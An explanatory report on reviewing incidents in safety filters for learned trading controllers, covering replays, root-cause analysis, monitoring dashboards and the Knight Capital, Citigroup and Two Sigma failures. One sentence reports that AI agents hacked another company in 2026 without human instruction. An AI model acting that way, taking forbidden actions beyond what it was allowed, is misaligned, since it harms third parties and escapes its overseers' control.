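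The duration in case C comes from following the position after the trade. Suppose the controller keeps proposing purchases of 50 and the filter rounds required sales up to whole contracts. The position falls from 530 to 515, 507, 503, 501 and 500. The cap changed at 10:15:11.4, and the last sale goes out just after 10:15:17. Slack is zero at all five steps, so under Zhang's levels there would be one S2 event followed by five S1 events. Grouped by cause, these events form a single incident that ends when the desk is back at its cap.

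Under the same rules, the stale feed is an incident because the filter worked from a false position and only the gateway prevented a breach. It is also urgent, since the feed may still be wrong. The isolated solver timeout is only logged, but it would become an incident if timeouts kept happening or the fallback broke a limit. The loss from higher volatility falls under the desk's ordinary loss limits, because every control worked and the futures could not have hedged that risk.

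## How an incident is reviewed from the logs

Cases B and C both count as incidents, and the slack total is 20 in both logs. Case B needs a corrected setting, while case C needs a change in how two limits interact. To tell them apart, reviewers contain the system, preserve the records, build a timeline, replay the step and test possible causes. They then agree on corrective actions and later check whether those worked.

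PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a US government-funded guide for hospitals, recommends a similar order under a protocol written in advance. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) lists detection, diagnosis, mitigation and postmortem. A trading desk can't always wait for a diagnosis before it acts. In case B, for example, the filter may let through another oversized purchase one second later.

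### Containing the system and saving the evidence

Switching everything off may not be safe, because the desk has sold options and its exposure keeps changing after the hedging stops. In both cases a better first step is to block purchases, allow sales and hand the hedge to a trader. The hedge may need more futures, which the block would prevent, so the trader should decide how long the block lasts.

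In case B the team can also restore the slack penalty immediately, but it should first save a copy of the faulty settings. A restart could erase the solver's starting point and any full records still in the temporary buffer. The team should ask the broker and the venue for their records from the same period.

A workaround can restore normal trading without fixing what caused the incident, so a return to normal trading is not enough reason to close the case. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft, found that code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of incidents but that only 7.6 per cent of fixes were code changes. Engineers may have repaired some of the bugs later.

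### Building the timeline

The timeline should start well before the first alert, because the time of that alert is a poor guide to when the problem began. In the Microsoft study, people rather than automated monitors detected 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent for other services.

For case C, the timeline combines records from the filter, the limit system and the venue:

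| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:15:11.000 | The filter reads a position of 480 and a cap of 600, then buys 40 |
| 10:15:11.400 | Market risk lowers the cap to 500 |
| 10:15:12.000 | The filter reads a position of 520 and a cap of 500 |
| 10:15:12.015 | The filter sends an order to buy 10 |
| 10:15:12.025 | The firm receives the venue's acknowledgement |
| 10:15:13 to 10:15:17 | Five sales take the position from 530 to 500 |

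The conflict began with the change of cap, about 0.6 seconds before the order that raised the alert.

In case B the important entry may be much older. If a software release cut the penalty from 1,000 to 10 the evening before, every trade since then is suspect. A program can rerun each step since the release with the old penalty and list the trades that come out differently.

### Five possible causes

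*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) links each possible cause of an incident to the records an investigator needs to test it. The table does the same for a trading filter.

| Possible cause | Fields to check | What would confirm it | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's proposal | Proposed action, full input, controller version | Correct inputs produce an unsuitable proposal, and a better one would have avoided the event | The event happens whatever the controller proposes |
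| Filter's specification | Limits, slack penalty, other settings, filter version | A correct solution to the problem as written is still a bad trade | The limits and settings match the approved ones, and those suit the situation |
| Solver | Status, tolerances, multipliers, unrounded trade | The trade fails the KKT conditions, or a second solver finds a better one | The trade passes an independent check within tolerance |
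| Input data | Position, last trade, market data, read time | The stored inputs differ from the broker's or venue's figures for that moment | Independent records agree with the inputs |
| Execution after the filter | Approved trade, order identifier, gateway refusals, fills | The fills differ from what the filter approved | Every approved order matches its fills |

Suppose in both cases the broker's figures match the inputs and the venue's fills match the approved trades. This rules out the input data and execution as causes. The recorded trades and multipliers satisfy the KKT conditions, so the solver correctly solved the problem it was given.

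In case B, the controller's proposal of 50 contracts contributed to the slack, since any proposal up to 30 would have produced none. But the filter exists to handle such proposals, and with a penalty above 30 it would have cut this one to 20. The cause to fix is therefore the penalty in the specification. In case C, the filter would have bought 10 contracts even if the controller had proposed selling, so the proposal was not a cause. The specification is again at fault, but in its limits rather than its penalty.

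The table shows where the fault is, but not how it got there. PSNet distinguishes active errors, which occur where people work with the system, from latent errors, which are hidden problems that contribute to them. In case B, the active error is setting the penalty to 10. The latent error could be a settings page that accepts any number, or a release process that never tests the penalty.

Reviewers can use replays to identify a bad penalty within hours, but they may need weeks to learn why nobody caught it. Zhang sets deadlines of a day or less. By contrast, *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) reports that England's former rules for serious hospital incidents allowed 60 working days for a comprehensive internal report.

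### Rerunning the step with one change

A counterfactual replay recomputes the step with one thing changed. Reviewers should first rerun the step unchanged. If that doesn't reproduce the recorded trade, the record is wrong or incomplete, and the counterfactual replays can't be trusted.

| What changes | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Buys 40, slack 20 | Buys 10, slack 20 |
| Slack penalty of 10,000 | Buys 20, slack 0 | Buys 10, slack 20 |
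| Position cap of 600 | Buys 40, slack 0 | Buys 40, slack 0 |
| Rate cap of 50 | Buys 40, slack 20 | Sells 10, slack 0 |
| Proposal of 0 | No trade, slack 0 | Buys 10, slack 20 |
| A second solver | Same trade | Same trade |
| No filter | Buys 50, ends at 510 | Buys 50, ends at 570 |

The larger penalty removes the slack in case B, where the feasible range runs from −20 to +20, but has no effect in case C, where no trade satisfies both limits. Raising the rate cap to 50 resolves case C because the desk can then go from buying 40 to selling 10 in one step.

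Reviewers shouldn't just look for the change that removes the slack. In case C, for example, the cap of 600 removes it by letting the desk buy 40 contracts instead of 10, which would leave the desk at 560.

The second solver should use a different algorithm from the first, or the two may share a weakness. Reviewers should compare the solvers' trades rather than their multipliers, which may not be unique. The run without a filter shows how large the filter's effect was. Even in case C, the filter kept the position 40 lower than it would have been under the unfiltered proposal.

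All these results are exact, up to numerical error, because they concern one calculation whose inputs were logged. They show what the filter would have ordered, but not the price the order would have received.

### Why a longer replay is less certain

Suppose the firm wants to know how much the bad penalty cost over a whole day. After one step, the desk would have held 480 contracts instead of 500. The price might also have been slightly different, because the desk's own purchases push it up. The controller would then have received different inputs and might have proposed different trades, which would have moved the price again.

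*Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues, 2026) defines market impact as the price with a trade minus the price there would have been without it. Nobody can observe the price without the trade, so it has to come from a model. The paper's method keeps the randomness of the real market as far as the records allow, because simulating a fresh market would mix the effect of the trade with unrelated noise.

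The model treats possible orders from other traders as random points, each with a time and a height. An order arrives if its point lies below the current arrival rate. To construct an alternative history without the firm's trade, the program changes the rate but keeps the same points. Suppose buy orders were arriving at 5 a second, and the model estimates a rate of 4 without the trade. Each recorded order then has a four-in-five chance of appearing in the alternative history. If the model estimates a rate of 6, all the recorded orders appear, along with new ones at 1 a second. The records don't contain the heights or the points that produced no order, so the program draws them at random. Repeating the draws gives a range of alternative histories.

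Leclère and colleagues prove that the draws have the right distribution if the model is correct. The model is uncertain because it is so simplified that its queues of waiting orders can become negative.

Market replay, a method that takes fewer resources, replays the recorded orders and inserts the firm's alternative trade. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, point out that the replayed market barely responds to the new trade. They also build markets of simulated traders who do respond, though it is unclear how realistic these markets are. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) says that a replay becomes less realistic the more the tested program trades. Replay may still be good enough for small orders, as *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) argues.

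The recorded market data include other traders' reactions to the 40 contracts the desk bought, and those reactions remain in the replay even after the reviewer deletes the order. This probably matters little for a difference of 20 contracts over one second in a busy index future, but it could matter a lot for a whole day of different trades. In that case, the firm should run more than one market model and report the range of costs.

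### Choosing a fix and checking that it worked

In case B, someone could lower the penalty again after it is restored. To prevent this, the filter could refuse any penalty below the largest multiplier seen in stress tests unless a second person approves it. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, give a similar hospital measure as an example of a strong recommendation: software that requires a senior doctor to authorise changes to a patient's emergency-call criteria. They give sharing the lessons with the department as an example of a weak one.

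One apparent fix for Case C stops the slack alert without changing the desk's trades. Suppose the limit system lowers the cap to 540 for one second before lowering it to 500. The filter can then buy 10 with zero slack, because 10 is half of the remaining room, and the desk still reaches 530. A second later the filter sells 15, which the rate cap allows.

A better fix is to exempt sales that the barrier requires from the rate cap. The filter would then sell 10 at once, and the position would go from 520 to 510, 505, 502, 501 and 500. The desk would never exceed 520 and would be back at its cap one second sooner. Reviewers can calculate this path without a market model, provided the orders fill and the controller keeps proposing more than the barrier allows. They would need a model to estimate the cost, because a sudden switch from buying to selling may get a poor price.

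The firm should keep both cases as tests that run before every software release, and should judge the fix by the position as well as the slack. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) studied a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service and found that 93.8 per cent of recurring incidents came back within 20 days. It is therefore worth checking the live system after 20 days, but the firm needs to watch longer for a rare incident. If conflicts like case C arise at random about once every 63 trading days, there is a 73 per cent chance of seeing none in 20 trading days even if the fix did nothing. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 189 trading days, or nine months. Simulating a cut in the cap during rapid buying would test the fix in an afternoon.

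### ParallelCBF: a diagnosis that did not solve the problem

In *ParallelCBF*, Ma, Yang and Lu (2026) describe a halt, a diagnosis and a repeated test. Their software trains simulated drones with a safety filter. The tests used a simple two-dimensional world and involved no live trading.

Before a run, the software writes the pass criteria and alarm thresholds to a file and computes the file's hash, so that nobody can loosen them afterwards without detection. During the run, it keeps recent measurements in a rolling buffer. If a threshold stops the run, the software saves the buffer to disk.

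In the reported run, a neural network with about 65,000 parameters learned to copy a scripted pilot from 31,415 simulated flights. It then failed a flight test that required at least 85 per cent success, and the software stopped the pipeline before the next training stage. In the saved buffer, the training error fell from 0.368 to 0.082 over ten passes through the data, but only to 0.0595 over the next twenty. An audit found no fault in the data, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the network had too little capacity.

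Ma and colleagues replaced the network with a different type that had about 3.2 million parameters. Its best error on held-out data was 0.006. But when they repeated the flight test, none of the 200 flights succeeded, because every drone left the arena. They blame the training data, in which the scripted pilot always stayed inside the arena, so the network had no examples of how to recover near the edge. Limited capacity may explain the earlier network's high training error, although the replacement differed in type as well as size. Only the repeated flight test revealed that correcting this error had not fixed the failure that stopped the pipeline.

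The first report of that test was also wrong. It listed a collision for every flight, but the saved data showed a drone about 141 metres from the nearest obstacle. The simulator had used the same label for hitting an obstacle and leaving the arena.

In addition, a bug in how the software loaded its settings kept an overfitting alarm from ever going off. A hash can prove that nobody changed a threshold, but not that the program is using it. A trading firm that copies this design should trigger each alarm on purpose before relying on it.

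### Blame-free review and individual accountability

The main argument for blame-free review is that investigators need people to tell them what happened. The log can show that someone set the penalty to 10, but only that person can explain why it seemed reasonable. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* lists a history of blame and fear of punishment among the obstacles to learning from hospital incidents.

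Blame can also end an investigation too early. PSNet describes a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The review found 17 errors, including a scheduling system that identified patients by name instead of record number. If the review had stopped at blaming the nurse who sent the patient without a consent form, that system would have stayed in place.

In case C, a replay shows that the outcome would have been worse if market risk had waited a second before lowering the cap. With the cap still at 600, the filter would have bought another 40 contracts and taken the desk to 560. Challinor and colleagues used a scoring tool that marks reports down for blame language and counterfactual reasoning. Rerunning a program is a legitimate test, but a claim about what a person should have done, as a reviewer might make about market risk here, needs to start from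 what that person could see. If market risk's screen didn't show the desk's last trade, nobody there could have foreseen the conflict.

The case for individual accountability is that some acts are not honest mistakes. A developer might set the penalty to 10 instead of 1,000 by accident, because the form accepts any number, or on purpose, because the filter keeps blocking profitable trades. The filter's records would be identical, and reviewers who never ask about individuals would treat both cases the same way. Fixes also tend to be delayed when no particular person is responsible for them. The FCA found that some firms had not clearly documented who owned a control, which suggests that this is a real risk in trading.

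Hospitals and airlines often follow an approach called "just culture", in which honest mistakes lead to changes in the system, while reckless or deliberate acts can lead to discipline. A trading firm could do the same by keeping the technical review separate from any inquiry into conduct, with different people in charge. The reviewers would pass a case on only if they found signs of deliberate evasion, such as a bypassed approval. The firm should tell staff this rule in advance, because breaking a promise of no blame will discourage others from speaking up. Every corrective action should still have a named owner and a deadline.

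### Who should carry out the review

Someone outside the trading desk and the development team should lead the review and rerun the step from the stored record, because the people who built the filter have the most reason to conclude that it worked as designed. The developers know the filter best, so they should answer questions and check the technical findings. The lead reviewer also needs technical knowledge, which some compliance staff in the FCA's sample lacked.

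Bowditch and colleagues recommend that investigators be independent and professionally trained. They point to permanent investigation bodies in England and Norway that are independent of the hospitals involved. In their sample of 300 Australian hospital investigations, investigators identified a median of two contributing factors. They cite research on aviation incidents in which human-factors experts found 15 or 16. The incidents could explain this difference as much as the investigators do, and a longer list isn't always better. But 23 per cent of the hospital reports identified no contributing factors, which is hard to defend when the harm was serious.

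### Whether structured reviews prevent repeat failures

Most of the evidence on root cause analysis comes from hospitals and is discouraging. Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020), in *How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety*, reviewed 21 studies and found that only two showed some link between root cause analysis and better safety. They concluded that the method is useful for finding causes but not for putting effective measures in place.

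*Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) found more favourable results in US veterans' hospitals. All ten studies it reviewed reported improvements after hospitals acted on the recommendations, but the studies were retrospective and measured success in different ways. Hospitals also tend to investigate after an unusually bad period, so some improvement would be likely anyway.

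Weak recommendations may explain the poor results. Bowditch and colleagues rated only 6 per cent of the recommendations in their sample as strong, 51 per cent as medium and 43 per cent as weak. Changing the style of review may not be enough to strengthen recommendations. Challinor and colleagues compared seven older root-cause reports with seven newer ones from whole-system reviews, all from one English mental-health trust. The newer reports scored 1.73 out of 2 for quality, against 1.09 for the older ones, but most of the proposed fixes in both groups were administrative controls, the least effective category.

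There is better evidence for short team debriefings. *"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths* cites a meta-analysis in which they improved performance by 20 to 25 per cent on average. That figure measures how well teams work, not how often the same failure recurs.

Unlike a hospital, a trading firm can rerun the failed step and build the fix into the software, which should make strong fixes easier to find and test. None of these studies covers a trading firm, so it is unknown whether this also reduces repeat incidents.

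## What past trading failures show about alerts and logs

Regulators have published detailed accounts of failures at three trading firms: Knight Capital in 2012, Citigroup's London broker-dealer in 2022, and the investment manager Two Sigma, which settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in January 2025. A safety filter on a learned controller would depend on the same kinds of software releases, limits and staff to watch its warnings, although none of these cases involved such a filter. Knight's fault was in an order router, Citigroup's failure began with a typing error, and Two Sigma's models forecast prices rather than choosing trades. The questions for each case are what the firm recorded, who saw it, what it could have prevented and what was missing.

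No 2025 or 2026 incident involving a learned trading controller appears to be public. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, but this was a payment error, not a trading error. In a 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. Hall's *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* asks how regulators could respond if AI agents did something similar in securities markets, which is still a hypothetical case.

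The lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined Citigroup over the 2022 error. Its *Final Notice* (2024) also describes three smaller trading errors that had happened at the firm three to six years earlier. Without the 2022 error, these might never have become public.

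### Knight Capital: 97 messages before the market opened

Knight was a US broker-dealer whose router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. In July 2012, Knight updated the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

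The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the function. The 2012 code reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server, which kept sending out smaller orders regardless of how many had already been filled.

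In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of unwanted short sales in 74 others, and it lost more than $460 million.

From about 8:01, the faulty deployment also affected orders meant for early trading, and an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff. It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. The messages named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event.

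That conclusion may overstate how useful the emails were. Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, so a message saying that it was disabled could have sounded like good news. A reader would have had to ask why the router was calling it at all to notice the problem. The order also doesn't include the number of such emails the group received on a normal day. A message such as "server 8 is running different code from the other seven" would have been much harder to misread, and a program could have produced it by comparing hashes of the code. A firm that runs several copies of a safety filter can make the same comparison using the filter version in each decision record.

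Senior staff noticed a problem at the open, when a holding account with a limit of $2 million was filling up. The account took trades that the system couldn't match to an unfilled customer order. It also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raise an alert or stop any orders, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions eventually came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

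Knight had no control that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it. Another part of its software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router. For a learned controller, the equivalent is to compare the total the filter approved with the total the execution algorithm sends out, and to stop when the total sent exceeds the total approved.

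Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to find the cause while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running Power Peg too. Undoing the latest release is often a sensible first step, but engineers need to know which version each machine is running and what the older version will do.

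An earlier loss could have led Knight to look for such weaknesses. In October 2011, one of its desks quoted prices from test data left over from a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight settled for a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Its trading loss was 38 times that amount. The case was the SEC's first under the rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

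### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one window

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollar value. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the trade's size in a field that relied on an outside price feed, but the feed was unavailable. The software substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended trade. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them. Showing an error message would have been safer than substituting a price.

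At 08:56 a window opened showing the first 18 of 711 warnings. The full list would have filled 40 screens. The PRA counted 65 warnings about hard blocks, mixed in with the soft ones. The trader could select "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, because the software lacked the market data to calculate one.

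A clearer window might not have prevented the error. The next window gave a short, correct warning that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell, and the trader still clicked "OK". Someone who confirms trades all day can easily click through a warning without reading it. Firms should therefore use hard blocks to catch gross errors and keep warnings for trades that need judgement.

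Citigroup did have hard blocks, but they applied to the individual orders in a basket rather than to the basket as a whole.

| Control | Setting on the day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on each order | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Soft blocks on each order | $50 million, or 30 per cent of the stock's average daily volume | The trader overrode them |
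| Soft block on the whole basket | $100 million | The trader overrode it |
| Hard block on the whole basket | None in London | One like New York's, set at $4 billion, would have stopped everything |
| Hard block relative to daily volume | 95 per cent, but only for orders that bypassed the execution algorithms | Would have stopped everything if it had applied |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | On | Stopped seven orders worth $7 billion |
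| Automatic suspensions during execution | Four controls | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |

One of the four suspension controls paused trading in a stock when its price moved too far, but it suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the error.

By the time the trader cancelled the basket, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The total would probably have been far higher if the trader had not chosen an execution algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day. A European share index fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The episode became known as the Nordic flash crash. Pre-trade controls have concerned regulators since then, including in ESMA's 2026 briefing.

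### Why the monitoring teams missed the order

The team that normally watched such orders was on scheduled leave. At 08:48, it handed the job to a desk that mainly monitored orders from outside clients. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, that desk received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. Nobody escalated them. As the market fell, the desk called other trading desks and checked newswires to find the cause, which was visible on its own monitoring system.

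Another team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software hid 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it received. The hidden alerts covered most of the order's value. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader was the first to find the mistake. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen, expecting a long position of about $1.1 billion, and saw a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. The useful signal was a single number, and only the trader knew what it should have been. A hedging desk could show its trader the position it should hold next to the one it does hold.

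Hiding alerts can be reasonable when there are too many to read, but the choice should depend on how much money is involved. The 284 alerts came from one basket, and the system displayed enough information to link them to one trader. Grouped together, they would have formed a single alert for a $189 billion order, which would have ranked above every other alert that morning. The PRA found that Citigroup had known about this problem since a smaller error in May 2018, which lost the firm $2.7 million. Its monitoring tool didn't rank alerts by size then, and staff saw that a large sell order had been rejected only after the closing auction had ended.

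Citigroup also had evidence that traders dismissed warnings. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody checked whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. That November, a trader closed a window correctly warning that the system would apply price limits to a basket, then wondered why the orders were taking so long. The trader explained that the window appeared often. Removing warnings about harmless events would change that habit more than telling traders to be careful.

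An error in May 2021 had the opposite cause, which was that there were no alerts. Citigroup's systems sent an exchange more than a million orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed before Citigroup did. In January the firm had switched off a redundant check, and a software bug had also switched off the control against duplicate orders. That control raised no alert because it was off, much like the disabled alarm in ParallelCBF. A trading firm could test each control every morning by sending an order that the control should reject, in a mode that cannot reach the market.

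After the 2022 error, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion hard block on whole baskets in London and cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit would have stopped the original mistake, but it is still 69 times the size of the intended trade. A limit based on what each desk normally trades would catch smaller errors, though it would also stop more legitimate trades.

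The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling.

### Two Sigma: changes after approval

Citigroup also had trouble controlling who could change a limit. According to the PRA, its equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size of electronic quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but nobody could have relied on it while the traders it was meant to restrain could change it.

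At Two Sigma, the same weakness affected the models themselves. The SEC found that employees had identified vulnerabilities in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. The main vulnerability concerned who could change the models' parameters. During that period, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) describes the separate civil case against that employee, which alleges that the changes began in November 2021, more than two and a half years after the firm knew of the weakness. The changes made supposedly distinct models effectively copy other models' forecasts. As a result, Two Sigma traded securities for clients in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended. This harmed some clients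 by at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. It also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, in a settlement that also covered a breach of whistleblower rules.

Limits on individual orders offer little protection against this kind of change. Suppose ten models each contribute a tenth of a trading decision. If five of them start copying one of the others, that model's forecast makes up 60 per cent of the decision, even though every order may look normal. The low slack penalty in case B is similar because the solver works correctly but solves a problem that nobody approved.

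Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that the modeller received about $23 million in inflated pay, tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and, when the firm discovered the changes, made more to hide the earlier ones. These remain allegations, and the modeller was a fugitive when the office announced the charges. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), the modeller blamed the firm's weak controls on a dispute between its founders.

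To catch the alleged changes to its models, Two Sigma would have needed a program that compared a hash of each model's parameter file with a list of approved versions and refused to trade on a mismatch. Storing the hash, as the sample decision record does for the controller, would not have been enough. A desk that runs this check at every decision would detect a changed file at the next step, whereas the alleged changes went on for 21 months. The people who build the models must not be able to edit the approved list. If the firm also keeps an append-only history of changes, trying to cover up one change with another only adds a second entry.

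This check shows that a file has changed, but with a neural network it gives little indication of what the change will do. It also can't detect a model that passed its tests on misleading data, because that model would be on the approved list. A controller that keeps learning while it trades would fail the check after every update, so the firm would have to freeze its parameters between approvals or approve the updating process itself.

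### Who has to act on a signal

An alert needs an owner, but Citigroup's case shows that an owner may not be enough. The desk that had accepted responsibility for the 284 alerts that morning was also answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it was covering for a monitoring team with a position that had been vacant for a year. An owner needs enough time and knowledge to respond, and the authority to stop trading without first finding out who placed the order.

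The alert's owner may still respond too slowly. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute its router ran. Zhang's one-day deadline for reviewing positive slack suits an investigation, but it would be too slow to stop such a loss. Each serious alert therefore needs a time limit and an automatic action if nobody responds in time. For example, if an alert about an excess position goes unanswered for a minute, the system could block any trade that would increase the excess.

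Automatic stops can also halt hedging. That is a good reason to limit them to conditions that are almost never false alarms, such as an order with no matching filter record or a parameter file that nobody approved, but not to omit them entirely. Knight and Citigroup both knew how to build the control they lacked. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded limits on profit and loss, and Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets for nine years.

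Two Sigma's employees had already found the weakness, so they did not need an alert to discover it. Like an alert, a known weakness needs an owner and a deadline. It also needs a rule for what happens if the owner misses the deadline, such as suspending the affected models.

An alert belongs in the log if staff can't say who must respond to it and what that person must do. On a screen, it only makes other alerts harder to see.

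## What the logs show over weeks and months

A controller can get steadily worse without producing any trade that deserves an alert. Suppose that in January the filter changes 8 per cent of a desk's proposed trades, by an average of 5 contracts each, and that in March it changes 4 per cent, by an average of 30. Someone who watched only the intervention rate would see it halve and think the controller had improved, but the filter now removes three times as many contracts a day.

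Six trends are worth following, and each has a blind spot.

| Trend | A common reason for a rise | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | The desk is working closer to its limits | The size of each change |
| Distance between proposed and executed trades | Proposals have become more extreme | Poor proposals that break no limit |
| Share of interventions due to each limit | For the rate cap, faster markets or repeated reversals | A rise in all limits at once |
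| Slack, limit by limit | Limits conflict more often, or someone lowered the slack penalty | A breach that the filter is already correcting |
| Solver failures | Hard limits conflict, or the data are badly scaled | A wrong answer with a status of "solved" |
| Latency | Harder problems or a busy machine | Delays outside the solver |

The distance should be measured in contracts for each instrument. It should leave out the shift that the cost term causes, because otherwise a change in trading costs will look like a change in the controller.

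### Tail-Safe's dashboard

Zhang proposes a dashboard with a threshold, an owner and a response for each signal.

| Signal | Example threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest limit | No-trade band or rate cap above 60% for a day | Market risk, then trader | Tighten the bands, reschedule trades |
| Slack total | Any value above zero | Model risk management and compliance | Open an incident, apply a penalty, freeze trade size |
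| Solver | 95th percentile of solve time above 20 ms, or over 0.1% of runs not optimal | Operations | Warm-start the solver, switch to a backup, add capacity |
| Rate utilisation | 95th percentile above 0.9 for an hour | Market risk, then trader | Cut the rate cap, stagger hedges |
| Sign gate | Under 85% of trades pass during the day | Model risk management | Audit and recalibrate the gate |
| Change in the controller per training update | 95th percentile above a set limit | Model risk management | Penalise change more, slow the training schedule |
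| Tail coverage | More than 0.02 from its target | Model risk management | Retune the sampling, use larger batches |
| Focus on extreme losses | Fails to tighten on schedule | Model risk management | Hold the schedule, check the variance |

The last three rows track training, so they say nothing about a live controller with fixed parameters.

Zhang offers the thresholds as examples, calls them conservative defaults and expects each firm to set its own. The paper doesn't test how often any of them would raise a false alarm or miss a fault, and some look badly placed. For example, the band and the rate cap were the dominant limits near option expiry in the simulations, so the 60 per cent alarm could go off before every expiry with nothing wrong.

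The tail-coverage alarm may not go off even when coverage is far below target. Tail coverage is the share of training samples that come from the worst outcomes. If the focus is on the worst 2.5 per cent, Zhang's suggested target of 1.5 times that share is 3.75 per cent. Coverage could fall to 1.8 per cent, less than half the target, without triggering the alarm.

A 95th percentile also leaves out the slowest 5 per cent of runs. At one decision a second, that is 1,170 runs a day, and all of them could miss their deadlines without changing the figure. A count of missed deadlines would be more useful. The 20-millisecond threshold suits a desk that decides once a second, but it is 200 times too long for a system that makes 10,000 decisions a second.

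Zhang says infeasibility, where no trade satisfies the hard limits, was rare in the synthetic tests, but gives no frequency. The paper mentions a tabulated feasibility rate and an incident table but includes neither. "Rare" could mean one step in a thousand, which is 23 a day for this desk, or one in a million, which is about one every two months. The only related result is that feasibility fell when Zhang removed the sign gate and stopped shrinking the band near expiry. Removing a limit can't make a given step infeasible, so the drop must have come from the positions the desk reached later.

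### The weekly and monthly reviews

Zhang also lists five subjects for weekly or monthly review:

- which limits are tightest, broken down by market regime and time to expiry
- the average distance between proposed and executed trades, and how much profit it cost
- the feasibility rate and slack over time, with root-cause analysis of any spikes
- actual extreme losses compared with the level that training targeted
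- changes to the controller's parameters and to the limits, with sign-offs

The breakdown by time to expiry would correct the false alarms just described. The list of changes is probably the most valuable item, because reviewers need it to interpret all the others.

The cost of interventions is much harder to calculate than it appears from the list. Zhang refers to an appendix for the calculation, but that appendix covers triggers and storage. The calculation is easy for a single step. In case A, the filter removed 30 contracts, so if the price then rose by $100 per contract, the desk missed a gain of $3,000. Over a month, the result depends on a market model, as it does in any long replay. Missed profit is also not necessarily a cost, since the limit exists to stop the desk from taking the risk involved.

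### Why a falling intervention rate is ambiguous

The rate in the opening example fell from 8 to 4 per cent. The controller may have improved, but the market may also have calmed, someone may have loosened the limits, or the logging may have failed. The decision records contain most of what a reviewer needs to distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
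|---|---|---|
| Better controller | Run the January and March versions on the same stored inputs | The March version proposes fewer trades that break a limit |
| Calmer market | Compare days with similar volatility and similar room under the limits | The rate on comparable days has not changed |
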